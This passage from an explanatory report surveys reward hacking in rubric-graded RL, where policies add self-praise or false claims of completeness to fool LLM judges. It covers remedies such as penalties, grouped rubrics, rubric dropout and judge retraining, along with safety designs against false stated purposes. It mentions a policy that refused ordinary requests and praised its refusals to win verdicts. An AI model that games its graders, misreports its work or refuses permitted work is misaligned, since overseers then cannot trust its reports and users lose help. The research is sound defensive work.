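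The all-or-nothing reward probably made the new criterion more effective. If a developer added a 2-point criterion against self-praise to the 23-point rubric on the pH of water, an honest answer that omits the 4-point item would score 21/25, or 0.84. If the answer also claimed to be complete and the judge believed it, it would lose 2 points and gain 4, raising its score to 0.92. Under an all-or-nothing reward, the same answer would score 0 as long as the judge noticed the self-praise.

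The drawback of an all-or-nothing reward is that good but imperfect answers also get nothing. A policy with an independent 80% chance of meeting each of eight criteria would be rewarded for only 17% of its responses. He and colleagues found that the all-or-nothing reward led to a better overall score than a reward for the share of criteria met (58.1% against 53.6%). However, their test also counts only responses that meet every criterion, which favours training on the same rule. Even so, the proportional reward did better on multi-turn conversations (64.4% against 56.4%).

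The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes similar rules that Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, wrote for a model that judges its own outputs. The model compares pairs of its responses against several rubrics. One rule forbids opening with a compliment to the user, and another forbids any sentence or clause explaining why the response is good or how it fulfilled the request. The model may weigh most such rules against its other preferences, so breaking one doesn't necessarily disqualify a response. When training the model to follow instructions, the company added a separate check for responses that falsely claim to have followed them.

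The report gives no measurement of these rules' effect where it describes them. It acknowledges that they also discourage disclaimers and hedges, such as a warning that an answer may be wrong, so the model may sound more certain than it should. Reward models already tend to penalise expressions of doubt, and the rules would add to that bias. The check for false claims avoids this problem in principle, because it does not penalise honest remarks. But to identify false claims, the checker must work out whether the response complied, which is the task the judge was failing at.

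### Other changes to the reward

The remaining changes to the reward target reward hacking in general, so their effect on appended justifications is partly a matter of inference.

A fixed list of forbidden behaviours covers only what its writers foresaw. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, used a language model to extend the list during training. Every five steps, this model read 32 of the policy's responses, marked to show which ones the reward model was encouraging. It looked for bad habits among those and wrote at most one new penalty. A smaller model then checked every response for all the penalised behaviours:

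training reward = reward model's score − λ × (number of penalised behaviours found)

The researchers set λ to 0.5 and dropped a penalty once the policy stopped triggering it. They trained a 35-billion-parameter model on counselling conversations and, separately, on short stories. When trained with the reward model alone, the counselling policy peaked at 3.69 on an outside benchmark and ended at 3.37. With the evolving penalties, it peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.80. The story-writing policy ended at 60.5 with the penalties and 54.8 without them. In both tasks, the policy trained with penalties scored lower on the reward model, as one would expect if the other policy's extra points had come from exploiting the reward model.

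This method can catch a habit only after it has started to spread. Until a penalty explicitly covered counselling replies that began with "Okay", their share grew as fast as it did without penalties. A penalty that is too small also leaves an incentive to keep the habit. If a reward model overrates a sentence by 0.8 points and the penalty is 0.5, the policy still gains 0.3 by including the sentence. The method also requires a large model to propose penalties and a check of every response, which came to about 100,000 checks in each 200-step run.

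Ordinary rubric rewards add up separate criteria, so a policy can make up for a deduction by earning points on other criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) argues that this is their main flaw. It proposes ProRubric, which sorts the criteria for each medical question into two to five groups, such as ruling out emergencies and deciding where to send the patient. A response earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in that group. Each group also has a failure clause, which names something, such as delaying urgent care, that forfeits the group's points whatever else the response contains.

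Grouping changes how much the policy gains from meeting each criterion. Suppose a group has four equally weighted criteria. If they count separately, meeting one more always earns a quarter of the group's points. If they count only together and the policy meets each of the other three half the time, meeting the fourth earns an eighth of the points on average. Once the policy reliably meets the other three, meeting the fourth earns all the points.

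Before training, the researchers edited a small model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the reward changed. A harmless paraphrase changed the reward by about 1 point under each scheme.

| Edit to the answer | Separate criteria | Same criteria, grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a specific item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
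| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

The first edit comes closest to a bare claim, since it mentions something without doing the work. Grouping removed the reward for this edit. ProRubric's rewritten criteria restored a little of it, but its failure clauses heavily penalised the needless test.

The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B and scored it on physician-written criteria that were not used in training. The untrained model scored 54.1, the model trained on separate criteria 26.0 and the one trained with ProRubric 36.8. ProRubric recovered less than half of the loss, though it covered more of the benchmark's detailed rubric than either alternative. ProRubric groups the criteria once, before training, but the researchers did not measure how much extra computation the judge needs to process the longer criteria.

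A failure clause could forbid unsupported claims of success, although nobody seems to have tested one. Grouping the criteria would not be enough to protect against such claims, because a judge that accepts a claim of full coverage will mark every criterion in every group as met.

The same limit applies to dropping criteria at random, a less demanding remedy that Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested in *Rubric Dropout*. At each training step, they ignored about 30% or 50% of a rubric's criteria, dropping the same ones for every response to a prompt to keep the comparison fair. A trick that satisfies a single criterion then raises the score only when that criterion is kept, but a claim that leads the judge to credit every criterion still earns full marks.

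Yang and colleagues trained policies with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and checked them with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that cost 20 times as much. Without dropout, Sonnet's score for an 8-billion-parameter policy on science questions fell 21.5 points from its peak. The score fell 18.0 points with 30% dropout and 16.4 points with 50%. On medical questions, 50% dropout raised the average score late in training by only 2 points. Dropout needs no extra calls to the judge because the judge already marks all the criteria at once.

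Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. The researchers' analysis suggests this is because, averaged over many random selections, dropping criteria leaves the direction of the incentives unchanged and only adds noise, mostly to responses that lead because of a single criterion. Rubrics also contain overlapping criteria. If three criteria measure much the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only 12.5% of the time. A variant that drops similar criteria together improved the results further.

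The reward in *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) combines coverage, the share of the rubric that a response meets, with precision, the share of its sentences that are both necessary and factually correct. If the two count equally, a response of nine necessary and correct sentences that meets 80% of the rubric scores 0.89. Adding a sentence of self-praise lowers precision to 90% and the reward to 0.85. But if the judge accepts that sentence as necessary and correct, and credits it with another tenth of the rubric, the reward rises to 0.95.

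On medical questions, a policy trained with this reward won 68.0% of comparisons with the original model, while one trained on coverage alone won 10.6%. The first policy's answers were also much shorter. However, computing the reward requires a model to split each response into sentences, match them to the criteria and check their facts. All the graders considered for this job agreed only moderately with stronger models on which sentences were necessary.

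In all these methods, a language model still decides whether a response has met a criterion. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, used ordinary programs for part of that decision. For a question about an image, a model extracts a value from the response, such as a time or a position, and a program compares it with the right answer. The extracting model never sees the right answer, so it can't copy that answer by mistake. A statement that the response is correct contains no such value, so it should earn nothing.

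A language model judges the remaining criteria from a written reference without seeing the image. If it saw the image, it might work out the answer itself and credit a response that never gave it, much as Mahmoud and colleagues' weak judge credited unstated points. A response that fails any essential criterion gets zero reward. Averaged over 15 benchmarks, this training beat training that checks only the final answer by 0.8 to 1.7 points, depending on the training data. Audits of the judge also found fewer undeserved passes. But a program can't check whether advice is good or an argument is sound, and justifications are most likely to mislead a judge on such questions.

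### Training the judge to ignore justifications

Another approach is to retrain the judge. A developer could collect pairs of texts that differ only in a justification and penalise the judge for scoring them differently:

loss = usual training loss + α × (r(x, y) − r(x, y + j))²

Here x is the prompt, y the response, j the justification and α the strength of the penalty. If a claim of completeness raises a score by 0.8 points, the squared term is 0.64, and training will tend to shrink the gap. The usual loss is still needed, because a judge that gave every response the same score would bring the new term to zero.

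The term is based on the assumption that an added justification should not change the verdict. This is true of a bare assurance, but an added derivation may complete an incomplete answer, and a medical emergency may justify jumping a queue. A judge trained to ignore these would make the same mistake as the early models that cited the literal rule and overlooked the circumstances.

Zero is usually wrong for stated purposes as well. Suppose a safety classifier's score is the natural logarithm of the odds of malice. Bayes' rule then says that a claim should change the score by

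ln [P(claim | malicious) / P(claim | honest)]

The correct change is ln(0.5), or −0.69, in the earlier example, where 20% of malicious requesters and 40% of honest ones claimed a professional need. It becomes ln(2.5), or +0.92, once every malicious requester makes the claim. A penalty on any difference would push the change towards zero in both cases. A developer could use an estimate of the correct change in the formula instead, but would have to keep updating it as requesters changed their behaviour.

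The closest tests of such a penalty used paraphrases. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to give a response and its paraphrase similar scores, with α set to 10. They measured how often it preferred the better of two responses, both on the original text and after 28 kinds of alteration, such as typing errors, added quotation marks and added meaningless phrases.

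| Type of question | Standard model: original → altered | Model trained on paraphrases: original → altered |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% → 54.1% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

The penalty made the model more consistent but lowered its accuracy on unaltered text by 1.7 to 5.7 points. On safety questions, the more consistent model was less accurate than the standard model even on altered text, possibly because the training data contained no safety examples. When Wu and colleagues used each model to pick the best of 64 responses or to train a policy, another language model chose the more consistent model's results in up to 59% of comparisons.

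Training on paraphrases helped with alterations absent from the training data, so it might help with justifications too. One of those alterations resembles a claim of quality, since it labels every line of the better program as bad and every line of the worse one as good. The averages in the table combine this test with many others, so they don't show whether the model learned to ignore the labels.

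Zhao and colleagues had a policy that learned to write only a generic opening phrase, so they retrained a judge to reject such answers. They took 20,000 questions, had GPT-4o-mini write solutions, kept only the first sentence of each and labelled them all as wrong. They added these to 160,000 ordinary examples and trained two Qwen2.5 models on the combined set. On one set of general reasoning questions, a typical opener fooled a judge trained only on the ordinary examples 10.9% of the time, compared with 2.0% for the retrained judge of the same size. The retrained judge did not become too strict in general. On 500 responses that people had marked, its agreement with them was 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

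These examples were easy to label because an opening sentence alone is never a full answer. A justification usually comes with an answer that may be right or wrong, so a judge that learned to reject every text with a justification would reject good answers too. To prevent this, the training data would need right and wrong answers, each with and without the justification. Zhao and colleagues leave to future research phrases at the end of an answer, including those that endorse the model's own work.

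He et al. trained a judge on a wider range of errors. Human experts had marked whether responses met each criterion and explained why. The judge first learned to reproduce these evaluations on about 5,000 prompts, then received rewards for matching the experts' verdicts on about 14,000 more. Its F1 score, which reflects both missed and false detections, rose from 0.515 to 0.728. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.723 without this training.

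The researchers say, again based on examples, that the retrained judge was harder to exploit. When asked for a birthday invitation with only five exclamation marks, a policy trained with the original judge tallied its exclamation marks at the end and rewrote the invitation several times. A policy trained with the retrained judge wrote the invitation without commentary but used ten exclamation marks. The retrained judge seems to have discouraged the commentary more than the error.

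Retraining can also leave a judge with other weaknesses that the policy can exploit. Baldo and colleagues retrained their reward model on the habits that their penalties had uncovered, and the policy still learned to exploit it. Retraining also takes more work than adding warnings to the judges' instructions, as Cai and colleagues did, or requiring quotations, which exposed empty claims on RubricHub Science. A team can change instructions as soon as it finds a new weakness during a run.

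### Judging the answer instead of the purpose

A safety system can avoid much of the problem of false purposes by assessing how much harm an answer would do, whatever purpose the requester gives. OpenAI adopted this approach for GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that OpenAI's earlier models learned to comply or refuse according to a request's apparent intent. They give an example of two requests for the same information about igniting a material used in fireworks. The older model o3 answered one in full and refused the other, which sounded slightly more suspicious.

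The new training scores the answer on two scales from 0 to 1 and multiplies the results:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Suppose full instructions score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, general guidance scores 0.6 and 1, and a flat refusal scores 0.2 and 1. The rewards are then 0, 0.6 and 0.2, so the model learns to give general guidance. A cover story can't raise the reward for full instructions if the safety score depends only on their content. OpenAI also rewrote its policy on wrongdoing to judge answers by whether they would materially lower the barrier to harm. General explanations usually wouldn't, but detailed procedures and troubleshooting might.

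Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a small reasoning model that were identical except that one had a new kind of safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5. They used about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT traffic and sampled four answers to each. In the small model, the new training made answers safer when a request could serve a good or a bad purpose, but made little difference to safety when the request was plainly harmless or malicious. They also report that the remaining failures were less severe and that the model was more helpful.

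The helpfulness measure sensibly leaves out unsafe answers, but the two models' averages may therefore cover different sets of prompts. The graders were also mostly language models, and the reward counts a well-reasoned refusal as helpful. One of the policies described earlier learned to get favourable verdicts from a judge by refusing ordinary requests and praising its own refusals, and the same strategy could inflate this helpfulness score.

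The method is most likely to disadvantage honest experts. In response to the fireworks question, GPT-5 withheld the figures and suggested consulting standards and manufacturers' data sheets and working under a licensed professional. Someone who already held a licence would have learned little. That may be acceptable if the details are dangerous enough, but under this method a model can't give experts more detail without relying on a claim it can't check.

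Stated purposes still count, but only in favour of refusal. If a user says that they want to cause harm, OpenAI's policy tells the model to refuse even general information that it would give to anyone else. Users can easily evade this rule by not stating their purpose, but it rarely affects honest users, since few of them would announce a harmful plan. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a more conservative design that keeps the existing boundary between answering and refusing, and adds explanations and safe alternatives to the refusals. If that boundary depends on apparent intent, a cover story could still turn a refusal into an answer.

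Anthropic relies more on the model's own judgment. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks Claude to be genuinely helpful while avoiding unsafe, unethical or deceptive actions. These aims conflict when the same information would help both an honest and a malicious requester. Shany notes in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that the document ranks priorities, gives examples of decisions and sets some hard constraints. A hard constraint applies whatever reason the user gives. For other requests, the model in effect has to weigh how believable the user's reason is against the harm that would follow if it were false.

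That flexibility can serve honest professionals better than a fixed limit on detail, but it also leaves room for persuasion. Shany complains that the constitution says little about how Anthropic uses it in training. Even a full account of the training wouldn't show how much an unverified claim changes Claude's decisions. Measuring that would require comparing Claude's responses to the same requests with and without the claim.

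### Checking who is asking

The alternative is to verify the claim, which Anthropic's 2026 report on misuse favoured for highly technical fields. In the worked example, suppose that 40% of honest requesters and 0.5% of malicious ones can pass an identity check. Out of 10,000 requests, 3,800 honest ones and an average of 2.5 malicious ones would come from verified users, so a verified request would have a 0.07% chance of being malicious. The professional claim alone lowered that chance only to 2.6%. For help so dangerous that the cut-off is 0.1%, the developer could serve only verified users.

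In this example, 60% of honest requesters would still not get help. Independent researchers, students and people at institutions that the developer doesn't recognise would be most likely to fail the check. The students whom chatbots refused during the cyber-defence competition had a legitimate reason for asking, but might have had no employer to confirm it. Developers would also have to collect and protect more personal information.

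Verification is also weak against insiders. Scientists in the Soviet biological weapons programme would have passed a check that they worked at a laboratory. Verified users can also share their access. The protection therefore depends on the 0.5% staying low. If 2% of malicious requesters got through instead, by deceiving the check or borrowing an account, the chance that a verified request was malicious would be 0.26%, well above the cut-off.
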